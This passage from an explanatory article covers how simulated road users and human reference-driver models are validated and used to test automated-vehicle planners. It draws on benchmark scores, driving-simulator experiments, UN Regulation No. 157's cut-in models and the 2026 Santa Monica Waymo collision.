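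### Deadlock and chain reactions

Four of the five planners scored lowest among cautious drivers, not aggressive ones. Deadlock may explain this. If the planner's car and the other cars all wait for each other, the planner doesn't reach its destination and scores zero.

Simulated drivers are especially prone to deadlock if they all run the same program. Four identical cars at a four-way stop receive equivalent information and make the same decision, so they all wait or all go. A programmer can break the tie by letting the car with the lowest identification number go first, but real drivers have no such number. Giving each simulated driver a random hesitation or a slightly different level of patience is closer to how people behave. Testers should also set a time limit to detect deadlocks and count them separately from collisions, because the two need different fixes.

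With more vehicles, one manoeuvre can also cause a crash further back. Suppose five cars follow each other along the main road at 50 km/h with 10 m between them. The vehicle under test pulls out, and the first car stops by braking at 4 m/s². Each of the others starts braking one second after the car ahead of it. To stop without a collision, the cars have to brake at these rates:

| Car | Braking needed |
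|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 m/s² |
| 2 | 4.8 m/s² |
| 3 | 5.9 m/s² |
| 4 | 7.8 m/s² |
| 5 | 11.3 m/s² |

Few cars can brake as hard as the fifth one needs to, so it would probably hit the fourth. A simulation of only the first car would miss this crash. A simulation of five IDM cars might miss it too, because the basic IDM formula has no reaction time. Real drivers can see brake lights several cars ahead, which makes the chain less dangerous than in this calculation.

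How a simulation handles crashed cars also matters. Distelzweig et al.'s benchmark removes a car after a collision, which keeps the simulation running but means the traffic behind never has to respond to the wreck.

### Who is at fault

In simulation, a collision may be the fault of the vehicle under test or of a badly modelled road user, so testers need a rule for assigning fault. In AETHER, the vehicle under test is at fault unless it was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. ReactSim-Bench tests the simulated road users instead, and counts a collision against one of them only if its position and heading at first contact show it was at fault.

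These rules are easy to compute, but they are based on the moment of impact and may miss an earlier mistake. The faulty five-second rule described in the section on scenarios makes the vehicle pull out when a car approaching at 60 km/h is 84 m away, and that car then hits it from behind. Under AETHER's rule, the vehicle would not be at fault, although it had failed to yield. Under RSS, which takes earlier events into account, it would be at fault for merging into an unsafe gap.

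Responsive traffic can hide an unsafe merge. If the approaching driver brakes hard enough, there is no collision to assess, and a planner that regularly forces others to brake may complete its tests without a collision. A tester can detect this by recording how hard other road users had to brake or swerve because of the vehicle. This measurement depends on how realistic the simulated drivers are, since a car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) that reacts to the merge too late will brake harder than most people would.

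## Checking simulated road users against human data

A planner's score depends on the simulated traffic around it, so a developer needs evidence that the simulated drivers behave like people. Developers use the word "realism" for three different claims that such evidence can support.

### Three meanings of "realistic"

Simulated traffic is statistically realistic if its speeds, gaps and braking have the same distributions as in real traffic. A model can also reconstruct an event if, given the start of a recorded encounter, it continues the encounter as the people did. Counterfactual validity, introduced in the previous section, requires simulated road users to respond as people would to actions that are not in the recordings.

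Suppose that in 30 of 100 recorded encounters at a yield sign, the driver on the main road braked for the merging car. A model whose drivers brake at random 30% of the time matches this statistic, but some of its drivers will brake for a car that is standing still. Another model might reproduce all 100 encounters perfectly by memorising them, yet have no sensible response to a car that does something else.

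Recordings often can't show which of two models is right. Suppose drivers in one model brake as soon as a merging car moves, while drivers in another brake only when it exceeds 5 km/h. If every merging car in the recordings passed 5 km/h within a second of setting off, the two models fit the recordings almost equally well. But if an automated vehicle creeps forward at 3 km/h to see past a hedge, only drivers in the first model brake.

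Safety testing needs counterfactual validity because it examines what happens when the vehicle under test behaves in its own way, and that behaviour may change with every software update. Rahmani and colleagues list counterfactual validity among the requirements that earlier surveys of the field did not address. Most data support only the other two claims, because a recording shows how a driver responded to one action but not how the same driver would have responded to a different one.

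### Recordings of real traffic

Drones and roadside cameras record road users without their knowledge. The INTERACTION dataset contains such recordings from junctions, roundabouts and merges in several countries, and the HighD dataset covers six sites on German motorways. In *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2022) prefer such data to recordings from instrumented cars, whose drivers may change their behaviour because they know about the equipment.

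The camera captures only positions. Researchers have to calculate speeds and accelerations from these, and they can't see when a driver pressed a pedal. Each vehicle is also in view only briefly. In HighD, the average is 14 seconds, over about 400 m of road. Researchers can't choose the starting positions either, so when one driver goes first, it is hard to tell whether that driver was assertive or just closer.

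Vehicle logs come from the sensors of a car driving in traffic. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset has more than 480,000 scenes, each nine seconds long, with positions recorded ten times a second. The main weakness of vehicle logs is that the car's sensors miss some of what the people around it can see. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who brakes for an obstacle hidden from the recording car. The log contains the braking but not the obstacle. A model trained on many such scenes may produce simulated drivers that sometimes stop for no reason.

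### Experiments with people

In a driving simulator, researchers can set the starting positions and record every use of the pedals. Most such experiments have one participant, who meets a vehicle that follows a program. These experiments can show how a person responds to a particular action, but not how two road users negotiate, because only the participant can decide to act differently.

A coupled simulator puts two people in the same virtual traffic, each driving a car, so they can negotiate with each other. They may still drive differently than on the road. Siebinga and his co-authors point out that participants feel no danger. In simple simulators, they also feel no motion and don't see the other car grow in their field of view as it approaches.

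Two recent platforms make such experiments easier to run. In *CommonRoad-Game*, a person with a steering wheel or keyboard drives among vehicles controlled by a motion planner. The program keeps simulated time in step with real time even when the planner is slow. The planner receives a forecast in which the human driver holds the current speed and steering angle, so a poor result may be due to the forecast rather than the planner. The platform can also save an encounter as a scenario for later tests, but the human driver is then a recording that can't react.

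*CARLAverse* (Rebling, Nenninger and Kriesten, 2026) connects driving, cycling and pedestrian simulators, whereas most earlier platforms link only two people. Each participant's own computer calculates the forces on the steering wheel or handlebars, which may need updating up to 1,000 times a second, while a central server coordinates the shared traffic. A cyclist in one laboratory could therefore meet a driver in another without a delay in the steering. The paper describes the design but leaves measurements of how well it works to companion papers.

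### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

The best-known public comparison of simulated road users is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, the competition that SMART won in 2024. It uses scenes from Waymo's vehicle logs:

1. The model receives a map and about one second of recorded traffic.
2. It simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, controlling every road user in the scene.
3. A scoring program measures what happens in these futures. Kinematic measures cover speed, acceleration and turning. Interactive measures cover the distance to the nearest road user, time-to-collision and collisions. Map-based measures cover the distance to the edge of the road, leaving the road and running red lights.
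4. For each measure, the program sorts the simulated values into a histogram and looks up the share that fall in the same bin as the recorded value. This share estimates how likely the model considered the real outcome.
5. The program combines the results into a score between 0 and 1. Kinematic measures count for 20%, interactive ones for 45% and map-based ones for 35%.

Suppose a recorded driver slowed to 30 km/h for a merging car. If the simulated driver drives at about that speed in 8 of the 32 futures, the likelihood is 0.25. If the simulated driver never slows down, the likelihood is close to zero.

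Even a perfect model would score less than 1. Suppose that in similar scenes, three quarters of real drivers keep their speed and one quarter slow down, and the model reproduces these proportions exactly. The recorded outcome then has a likelihood of 0.75 in three quarters of the scenes and 0.25 in the rest, for an average of 0.625. If 32 real drivers each drove the same scene, they would get the same score. Submitting 32 copies of the log wouldn't show what a perfect model would score, because the copies already contain the recorded outcome. A score of 0.78 therefore doesn't mean that the traffic is 78% realistic.

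Xiao, Feng and Yan (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling*, list scores on the 2025 version of the challenge, including one for their own model, RosettaSim. These are some of them:

| Model | Kinematic | Interactive | Map-based | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-K | 0.493 | 0.811 | 0.918 | 0.785 |
| RosettaSim | 0.491 | 0.811 | 0.917 | 0.783 |
| UniMM | 0.491 | 0.809 | 0.916 | 0.783 |
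| SMART | 0.485 | 0.809 | 0.915 | 0.781 |
| SceneStreamer | 0.449 | 0.808 | 0.913 | 0.773 |

The first four models have nearly the same overall score, within 0.004 of each other. The challenge's ranking also differs from a ranking by distance to the recorded paths. The model LLM2AD came closer to those paths than SMART (1.28 m compared with 1.39 m, using the best of the 32 futures), but its overall score was lower, at 0.778.

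### What the challenge does not measure

The challenge combines statistical realism with reconstruction. It doesn't test counterfactual validity, because the model controls every road user and never has to respond to an independently controlled vehicle. The scoring also rewards similarity to the log more than sensible driving. When Wang and colleagues tested CAT-K, the highest-scoring model in the table, its road users had a collision rate of 4.7% in runs lasting only seconds, whereas real drivers crash a few times per million miles.

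Reducing these collisions doesn't necessarily improve the score. Wang and colleagues first used simple rules to steer CAT-K away from bad actions. The collision rate fell to 4.2%, but the realism score also fell slightly, from 0.765 to 0.761. They then trained a second program to assess whether an action makes sense given everything in the scene, including things a recording car's sensors might have missed. When this program guided the choice of actions, collisions fell by 31% and traffic violations by 33%.

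In longer runs, the road gradually empties if a model only moves the cars it started with, because some leave the area within half a minute. Xiao and colleagues ran four models for 31 seconds. SMART and CAT-K, which add no new cars, had interactive scores of 0.83, while RosettaSim and InfGen, which do add them, scored 0.77 and 0.74. The researchers attribute the higher scores to lighter traffic, since a car on an emptier road has fewer others to hit.

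This explanation is plausible but convenient for them, because it accounts for their own model's lower score. Removing cars from RosettaSim's traffic and measuring the interactive score again would test it. Counting conflicts per encounter instead of per run would also make the comparison fairer.

Scoring a long run is difficult because after half a minute few simulated cars still have a counterpart in the log. Earlier researchers compared the simulated traffic with all the recordings pooled together, so fast traffic scored badly because most of the recorded traffic is slow. Xiao and his co-authors instead compare the simulation only with the recorded scenes most similar to it. In eight-second runs, where the standard challenge score is available, their measure had a correlation of 0.83 with that score, compared with 0.74 for the older method. Their measure is therefore a better substitute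 for the challenge score, but it has the same limitations.

### A driver model that chose the wrong manoeuvre

A simulated driver can stay close to the recorded path and still make a serious error, like the swerving plan in the opening section. Siebinga and colleagues therefore check a model in two steps. They first check its tactical behaviour, which is whether it chose the same manoeuvre as the human driver, such as changing lane or staying behind. They examine its operational behaviour, such as how much room it left, only if the manoeuvre is acceptable.

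They applied this method to a driver model that an influential automated-vehicle controller had used to predict how people would respond. The model assumes that drivers maximise a reward for keeping their preferred speed, staying in lane, staying on the road and avoiding other cars. A program infers from a recording of each driver how much each of these matters to them.

The researchers took 5,581 lane changes from HighD, all to the left. For 2,302 of them, the program could not find a consistent set of weights. They put each of the remaining 3,279 simulated drivers back into the scene it had learned from, and gave it perfect knowledge of where the surrounding cars would go. Every human driver had changed lane without incident. The simulated drivers did the following:

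| Behaviour | Share of simulated drivers |
|---|---|
| Changed lane | 40.2% |
| Collided | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the car ahead | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

Including the failed cases, the model reproduced the lane change in only 24% of the recordings. Some of the simulated drivers who stayed in lane may still have behaved plausibly, because real people in similar situations don't all make the same choice. But that variation doesn't account for the 42% who crashed or left the road.

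The experiment shows that a controller can work well in a simulator with a driver model that fails on real data. It tested only one older model, which planned just a fifth of a second ahead, so it doesn't show how newer models would perform. How much error is acceptable depends on what the model is used for. Siebinga and his co-authors suggest finding the largest prediction error at which the controller still drives safely, then checking whether the model's error stays below it.

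### How two people settle a merge

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) studied how human drivers negotiate a merge in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*. Nine pairs of participants merged repeatedly. Each participant saw both cars from above and controlled only the speed of their own. Neither had priority. The cars always started on a collision course, in one of 11 combinations of position and speed, and each pair drove each combination ten times. After a crash, the pair had to wait 20 seconds, which was longer than a whole run. The pairs crashed in 28 of the 990 runs.

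The starting positions and speeds mostly decided who went first. In five of the ten combinations that gave one driver an advantage, the same side went first every time, whichever pair was driving. In a sixth, there was only one exception. The researchers summarised the results with a formula for the probability that the left driver goes first:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −0.32 + 1.15·h − 3.41·Δv

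Here h is how many metres ahead the left car would be at the merge point if both drivers kept their speed, and Δv is how much faster it is going than the other car, in m/s. With a 4 m lead and equal speeds, the left driver goes first 99% of the time. With the same lead but a left car that is 0.8 m/s faster, this falls to 82%. The faster car goes first less often because it has to start further back to arrive with the same lead, which makes it look like the one that should give way.

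Researchers have labelled drivers in recordings "courteous" or "rude" according to whether they let others in, but this result suggests that the difference may come from where the cars happened to be. The same may be true of the cooperative and competitive drivers that Sun and colleagues identified in left turns at the Shanghai junction.

The participants also chose an acceleration and held it until something made them reconsider, rather than adjusting their speed continuously. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that people look for a plan that is good enough and keep it until it stops working. This conflicts with models in which drivers constantly calculate the best action, including many based on game theory. Such a model might still predict ordinary merges well, but it could fail when an automated vehicle changes its plan partway through a merge, because a person may stick to the old plan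 for a moment while the simulated driver adapts at once.

A developer could put simulated drivers into the same 11 starting situations and check who goes first, how long the conflict lasts and how often they change their acceleration. Siebinga's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic*, describes a model that reproduces these patterns. Each simulated driver has a plan, infers the other driver's plan from how their car moves, and replans when the risk seems too high. The model also reproduces the misunderstandings that occur when both drivers initially do the same thing. But the experiment helped shape the model, so reproducing its results doesn't test the model independently.

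The results may not apply to the yield sign, because the experiment deliberately gave neither participant priority. Participants also saw the road from above, which makes speeds easier to judge, and each merged with the same partner 110 times, often enough to learn that person's habits.

### Before and after each adjustment

In *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles for Automated Driving*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined the moments when a driver adjusts speed because of another vehicle. They measured how long each adjustment lasted, and the time-to-collision and relative speed at its start and end. They then compared the distributions of these five quantities between simulated traffic and recordings of real traffic at an American junction in the INTERACTION dataset.

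In the table, 0 means that the simulated and real distributions are identical, and larger numbers mean that they differ more. The researchers tested all versions at the same junction. They trained one version of their model only at a different junction. They trained another only to imitate recordings, without the final stage of training.

| Quantity | SMART | Hu's full model | Trained at the other junction | Imitation only |
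|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision before | 0.044 | 0.013 | 0.032 | 0.121 |
| Relative speed before | 0.053 | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.174 |
| Duration of the adjustment | 0.423 | 0.254 | 0.313 | 0.717 |
| Time-to-collision after | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.133 |
| Relative speed after | 0.214 | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.657 |

The full model and SMART had similar average errors against the recorded paths, 0.57 m and 0.59 m. But the full model was much better at reproducing how fast the cars were approaching or separating after the adjustment, a difference that a developer would have missed by checking only the paths.

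The comparison is less informative about which model is better. When trained only by imitation, Hu's model did worse than SMART on all five quantities. It overtook SMART only after a final stage of training that rewarded it for producing common values of those quantities. A high score on a measure is weaker evidence when the model was trained on it. SMART was also at a disadvantage because Hu and colleagues gave it placeholders instead of real map data.

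The version trained at the other junction still did better than SMART, so the model learned more than the driving patterns of a single junction. But matching each distribution separately doesn't guarantee that the right driver brakes at the right time, because a model could produce the correct number of late reactions in the wrong encounters.

The researchers also tested encounters in which something blocked the driver's view. Hiding the unseen vehicles from the simulated driver brought four of the five quantities closer to the real data. The difference fell most for the duration of the adjustment, from 0.646 to 0.317. If those vehicles are not hidden, a simulated driver at a junction may react to a car behind a lorry earlier than any person could. All of these encounters were between human drivers. Hu and his co-authors leave responses to an automated vehicle for future work.

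### Driving near an automated vehicle

People might treat an automated vehicle differently than a human-driven one because it may drive in an unfamiliar way, or because they may recognise it and have expectations about it. For example, a driver on the main road who expects a robotaxi to wait at the yield sign may not slow down for it. In the merge from the opening section, the gap shrank to about 7 m when the approaching car didn't brake. A simulator based on encounters between human drivers, in which the other driver usually slows a little, would show a larger gap.

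Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, tested the effect of driving style alone. Twenty people wore virtual-reality headsets and merged onto a motorway, or stayed on it while another car merged. Another participant drove the other car in half of their runs, and a working controller that predicts how people will respond drove it in the other half. The controller's designers had also created the driver model that failed on the HighD data. The participants believed they were always driving with each other.

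Of the 14 collisions, 11 involved the controller and three involved only people, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants spent significantly longer looking at the other car when the controller was driving it, and they reported feeling safe less often. Each car had its own colour, and 13 of the 20 participants noticed that cars of some colours drove differently. They described the automated cars as unpredictable, aggressive or reckless.

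Of these 13 people, five took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead of the strange car, while seven became more cautious and kept their distance or let it go first. A simulator that gives every driver the average of these responses would represent neither group. The drivers who speed up are particularly important for safety, because they close the gap that the automated vehicle may be planning to use.

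The experiment has several limitations. Most participants were students or researchers at a technical university, the virtual cars had no mirrors, and the questionnaire drew attention to the colours. It also tested only one controller, so people may react differently to commercial robotaxis. But it shows that a controller can have an acceptable record of completed merges and still make the people around it uneasy.

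Measuring the effect of people's expectations requires a different experiment. In some studies, researchers hide a human driver in a car that appears to be automated, so that participants respond to what they believe about the car rather than to how a computer drives. Scarì and colleagues also review field and simulator studies in which people followed automated vehicles more closely, accepted shorter gaps in front of them or felt more comfortable near them. People who trust a car they know to be automated may still dislike the way a particular controller drives, so these findings need not contradict the team's own result. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need both human and automated drivers, and would have to tell some participants truthfully which was driving and mislead the others or tell them nothing.

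Observations on real roads avoid the artificial setting. Scarì and his co-authors describe one study that used public videos of people's reactions to an automated car. Such videos can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test, but not how often it occurs. Robotaxi companies have much better data, because their vehicles record the traffic around them all day. Each company's logs could show how people respond to its current vehicles, though the responses may change as the software changes and people get used to the vehicles.

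### Which evidence supports which use

How closely simulated road users have to match people depends on what the developer wants to conclude:

| Use | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Checking that the software copes with busy roads | Speeds, gaps and traffic density match those on similar roads. |
| Re-running a recorded near miss with new software | The model reconstructs the event and responds plausibly once the new software departs from it. |
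| Searching for failures | The simulated road users do nothing that people wouldn't do. A person driving the other car can then check the important failures. |
| Choosing between two planners | The same planner does better with several different driver models, and both planners face realistic responses to their own style. |
| Estimating a crash rate | The model reproduces how people respond to this particular vehicle, including how often they respond badly. |

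The Sim Agents Challenge provides evidence for the first use and part of the second. The tests by Siebinga, Hu and their co-authors add evidence about manoeuvres and timing, which is useful when searching for failures. Neither the challenge nor these tests show how people respond to a new automated vehicle. To test this, a developer could freeze the simulated driver model in advance, have people meet the vehicle in a coupled simulator, and compare their responses with the model's predictions. The vehicle should also do things that are not in the model's training data, such as stopping halfway across the line.

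An experiment of this kind can detect a common error with a few dozen participants, but crash rates depend on rare behaviour. In the earlier yield-sign calculation, 2% of approaching drivers were inattentive. A random sample of 20 drivers would have a 67% chance of including none of them. About 150 drivers are needed for a 95% chance of including at least one, and about 3,000 to measure the share to within half a percentage point. Repeating the experiment with the same people helps much less than adding new ones, because one person's responses are not independent. People may also pay more attention in a laboratory than on their way home from work, so even a very large experiment could underestimate how often they react late.

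## The human driver as the standard for passing

Driver models also help testers decide which collisions count as failures. Some test cases end in a crash however well the vehicle drives, such as the earlier one that starts 3 m before the merge point at 30 km/h. To find out whether a person could have done better, a tester can rerun the case with a reference driver model in the vehicle's place. This model describes how a specified human driver would respond. If the model avoids the crash, the vehicle should have avoided it too. If the model also crashes, the collision is not a failure by that standard, though the tester can still compare how hard the two impacts were.

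### Which human?

The result depends on which driver the model describes.

| Standard | Who or what it describes |
|---|---|
| Average driver | Everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, tired or texting |
| Attentive driver | Someone sober who is watching the danger and responds at normal human speed |
| Competent and careful driver | Someone attentive and skilled who also anticipates danger, for example by slowing down near a school |
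| Best possible controller | A machine that responds instantly and brakes as hard as the tyres allow |

Crash-rate comparisons, such as Waymo's, usually use the average human driver as the benchmark. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay by an advocate of driving automation, objects that this average includes the worst drivers, which gives an advantage to a machine that never drinks or looks at a phone. Using the best possible controller as the benchmark instead shows whether a crash was physically avoidable, but sets a standard well beyond any human driver.

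Reference drivers also differ from the driver models used in simulated traffic. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) explains that simulated traffic should include human mistakes, such as those of the inattentive 2% of drivers in the yield-sign calculation. A reference driver should not make such mistakes, because a vehicle that only matched a driver who notices danger late would be unsafe. The reference driver should not be too timid either, or vehicles built to match it would obstruct traffic. Wang and colleagues recommend basing it on skilled drivers in critical situations, since everyday driving rarely shows the best that people can do.

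### The two models in UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway. Its 2023 text defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Annex 3 applies this idea to three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lane and reveals an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. In each situation, a case is "preventable" if a simulated competent and careful driver avoids the collision.

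The automated vehicle has to avoid preventable collisions. When a collision can't be prevented, it can only reduce the severity, according to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022). Under the regulation, automated vehicles are expected to avoid some crashes that the simulated human can't.

Annex 3 offers two driver models. One comes from Japan, where researchers set its values using emergency-braking experiments with trained drivers. The other uses fuzzy logic, which grades danger on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of applying a single threshold. For a cut-in, they work like this:

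| | Japanese model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the cut-in when | the other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | the other car's sideways movement and the distance ahead both indicate a risk |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to assess the risk + 0.75 s to respond | 0.75 s |
| Further condition | time-to-collision is below 2 s | none |
| Braking | 7.6 m/s², reached in 0.6 s | up to 4 m/s² for a developing risk, 4–6 m/s² for an imminent one |

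Neither model can steer. The 0.375 m allows for the normal wandering of a car within its lane.

### One cut-in, two verdicts

Suppose the automated vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and a car in the next lane at 15 m/s (54 km/h). That car starts moving sideways at 1 m/s and is 18 m ahead when it leaves its wandering zone. Both cars are 5 m long and 1.8 m wide, and each starts in the middle of a 3.5 m wide lane.

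The Japanese model crashes:

- During the delay of 1.15 s, the gap shrinks by 11.5 m, to 6.5 m.
- While the brakes build up to full force, the gap shrinks by another 5.5 m, and the closing speed falls from 10 to 7.7 m/s.
- The model needs a further 3.9 m to match the other car's speed but has only 1 m. It hits the car at a closing speed of 6.7 m/s (24 km/h).

To avoid this collision, it would have needed a gap of about 21 m.

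The fuzzy model reacts to the first sideways movement, when the gap is still 21.75 m. Its sideways check finds a conflict because the other car will reach the automated vehicle's path in 1.7 s, but the automated vehicle needs 3.2 s to get completely past that car. After the delay of 0.75 s, 14.25 m of the gap is left. Braking at 4 m/s² would take 14.1 m, and the model brakes harder than that as the gap closes, so it avoids the crash.

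The same cut-in is therefore preventable under one model but not the other. Annex 3 says that both can be used for guidance and doesn't rank them. A controller that braked at 8 m/s² as soon as the other car left its wandering zone would need a gap of only 6.3 m, so both models are far from the physical limit.

### Near-crashes that real drivers survived

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested whether the two models respond like competent and careful human drivers. They used SHRP2, an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in their own cars for up to three years. They selected events in which a slower car cut in abruptly and the volunteer braked just in time.

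A search of the database found 685 events. An earlier project reviewed 209 of them and kept 51, excluding, for example, traffic jams, events in which the volunteer steered instead of braking, and events in which distraction contributed. Olleja and colleagues dropped 13 more, mostly because the video was too poor, leaving 38. They worked out the other car's path by marking its position in the video, because the radar data had gaps.

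For each event, the researchers removed the volunteer's response by holding the volunteer's car at a constant speed from the moment it had begun to slow in the recording. The other car repeated its recorded path. They then ran the event three times, once with each of the two models able to brake and once with no braking. Without braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a collision.

| | Volunteers | Japanese model | Fuzzy model |
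|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Braked earlier than the volunteer | – | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later than the volunteer | – | 27 | 10 |
| Did not brake | – | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference in timing | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still fully in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |

The four events in which the Japanese model did not brake ended without contact. In three of them, the other car accelerated, so the time-to-collision was above the model's limit of 2 s.

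All three collisions involved a car that moved sideways quickly. The model has a fixed delay, so it brakes too late in the most urgent cut-ins. With the lanes and cars from the example above, a car drifting over at 0.5 m/s is 0.1 m across the line when the model starts to brake, while a car moving over at 1.5 m/s is 1.25 m across and already in the automated vehicle's path.

The fuzzy model, by contrast, braked more than two seconds before the volunteer did in five events, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Braking earlier than a volunteer isn't necessarily a fault, since a careful driver might do the same. There is stronger evidence that the model brakes too readily from a previous test on everyday German motorway traffic, described by Olleja and colleagues, in which it often braked for cars that never crossed the lane line.

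If the reference driver reacts too slowly, a vehicle can be approved and still crash where people would not. If the reference driver is too cautious, a crash may be classed as preventable because the reference driver had already slowed for a small movement that a competent person would have ignored. The standard is then stricter than intended, and vehicles designed to meet it may brake when the drivers behind do not expect it.

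Olleja and colleagues conclude that the models need substantial improvement if regulations are to include them. They suggest adding a measure of urgency, such as how soon the other car will enter the lane, and letting the simulated driver steer. They also want developers to test reference drivers on crashes and near-crashes as well as on ordinary traffic.

The volunteers' perfect record partly results from how the events were selected, because in every near-crash somebody avoided a collision. This probably doesn't explain the Japanese model's three collisions, since only three of the original 685 events were crashes. Two thirds of the volunteers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues point out that inexperienced drivers tend to detect hazards more slowly. If so, an experienced driver would have braked earlier, which makes the Japanese model look worse and the fuzzy model more reasonable.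 Excluding distracted drivers has the opposite effect. With only 38 events of one type, the study can reveal a fault in a model but not how often the fault would matter.

### Response times from surprise

Waymo's reference driver, NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict), is never drunk, tired or distracted. Olleja and colleagues recommend considering NIEON's approach for future benchmarks because it has no fixed reaction time. Engström and other researchers at Waymo model how drivers change their beliefs when something violates their expectations, rather than assigning them a fixed reaction time.

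A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why this makes the response depend on urgency. Suppose a driver thinks the car in the next lane is 49 times more likely to stay there than to cut in, and responds once a cut-in seems more likely than not.

- The car drifts slowly. Each tenth of a second of movement is twice as likely if the car is cutting in, so the odds against a cut-in fall from 49 to 24.5, 12.3 and so on. They drop below 1 after 0.6 s.
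- The car swerves. Each tenth of a second is ten times as likely if it is cutting in, and the odds drop below 1 after 0.2 s.

In both cases, the driver also needs time to move a foot to the brake.

Waymo's software avoided 82% of reconstructed fatal crashes when it replaced the driver who hadn't initiated them, but this doesn't show how many an attentive person would have avoided. In a separate study in 2022, Waymo reported that NIEON, its model of an attentive driver, avoided 62.5% of such crashes and its software avoided 75%. NIEON reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 84%, and the software reduced it by 93%. Most of the benefit therefore came from replacing the original driver with an attentive one, and the software added a smaller improvement. Waymo has since replaced that version of its software.

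### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle without passengers hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the vehicle detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company said that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, and said the difference demonstrated its system's safety benefit.

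Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that this comparison measures only the response after the child became visible. He argues that a careful driver would have taken extra care before then, because children often step out between cars when parents are dropping them off. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

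Waymo's figures show how much the earlier speed matters. Under constant braking, the distance needed to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of the initial and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph therefore takes the same distance as stopping from √(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph. If the vehicle had been travelling at 15 mph when the girl appeared, and had responded in the same way, it would have stopped before reaching her. The human in Waymo's model has less distance left for braking, but would have stopped from 10 mph. These are rough calculations from rounded speeds, and they assume the girl would have appeared in the same place relative to the car. They suggest an attentive human who had slowed in advance could have done better than Waymo's vehicle, despite slower reactions.

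It is less clear that a careful driver would have been going that slowly. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from March, gives the vehicle's speed as 17 mph. The limit was 25 mph, but the collision happened only about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The vehicle had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned a corner, so its low speed might reflect caution or just the recent turn.

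The girl had got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly in front of it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened a separate investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA is examining whether the Waymo vehicle drove with appropriate caution in those circumstances, including whether it kept to the speed limits. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* (2026) still listed the investigation of the collision as ongoing in April.

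Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged. It could also help outsiders judge which warning signs a careful driver would have noticed. The video alone would not let them check the 14 mph figure, which depends on when the model's simulated human starts to brake.

### Can a standard require care?

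Changing Lanes supports holding automated vehicles to the standard of a professional driver, such as a bus driver, but takes several objections seriously. One is that a critic can say after any crash that the vehicle should have been going slower, so a standard applied only in hindsight could never clear a vehicle. Courts judge human drivers in this way, but a developer has to decide in advance how the software will behave. Changing Lanes replies that the warning signs in Santa Monica were obvious beforehand, and that aviation and medicine have developed workable standards for judgement.

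Another objection is that companies may avoid difficult places if every incident there counts as a fault. A robotaxi service that operates only on wide, empty roads at night would be safe but nearly useless. A stricter standard could also delay vehicles that are already safer than the average driver, leaving more trips to drunk or tired drivers. According to the essay, the harm from delay is hard to dismiss, but the same argument would justify releasing any system that is safer than the average driver, however it behaves around children.

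Its proposed compromise is to set explicit requirements where the danger is easy to specify, such as school zones during drop-off, roadworks and streets around a stadium after a match. Elsewhere, companies would disclose what the vehicle perceived and how it responded, and regulators would state in advance that a bad outcome does not automatically imply fault. A simulator can test the explicit requirements directly. For example, a tester can measure the vehicle's speed past a line of stopped cars outside a school without simulating a child stepping out.

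### Better on average, worse in some cases

Li and colleagues warned that a good average can hide crashes that a person would have avoided. Suppose the reference driver crashes in 60 of 1,000 simulated cut-ins and the automated vehicle crashes in 20. The vehicle has two thirds fewer crashes, but eight of its 20 could be in cut-ins that the reference driver handled safely.

Under Regulation No. 157, each case is judged separately, so the eight crashes would count as failures. Someone who favors averages could reply that the vehicle still prevents 48 crashes and that rejecting it would lead to more deaths. This is a reasonable argument for using the vehicle while engineers work on the eight cases, but not for leaving those cases out of the results. The new crashes may also affect different people. If all eight involve motorcycles, for instance, the vehicle makes car drivers safer while exposing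 motorcyclists to a new risk.

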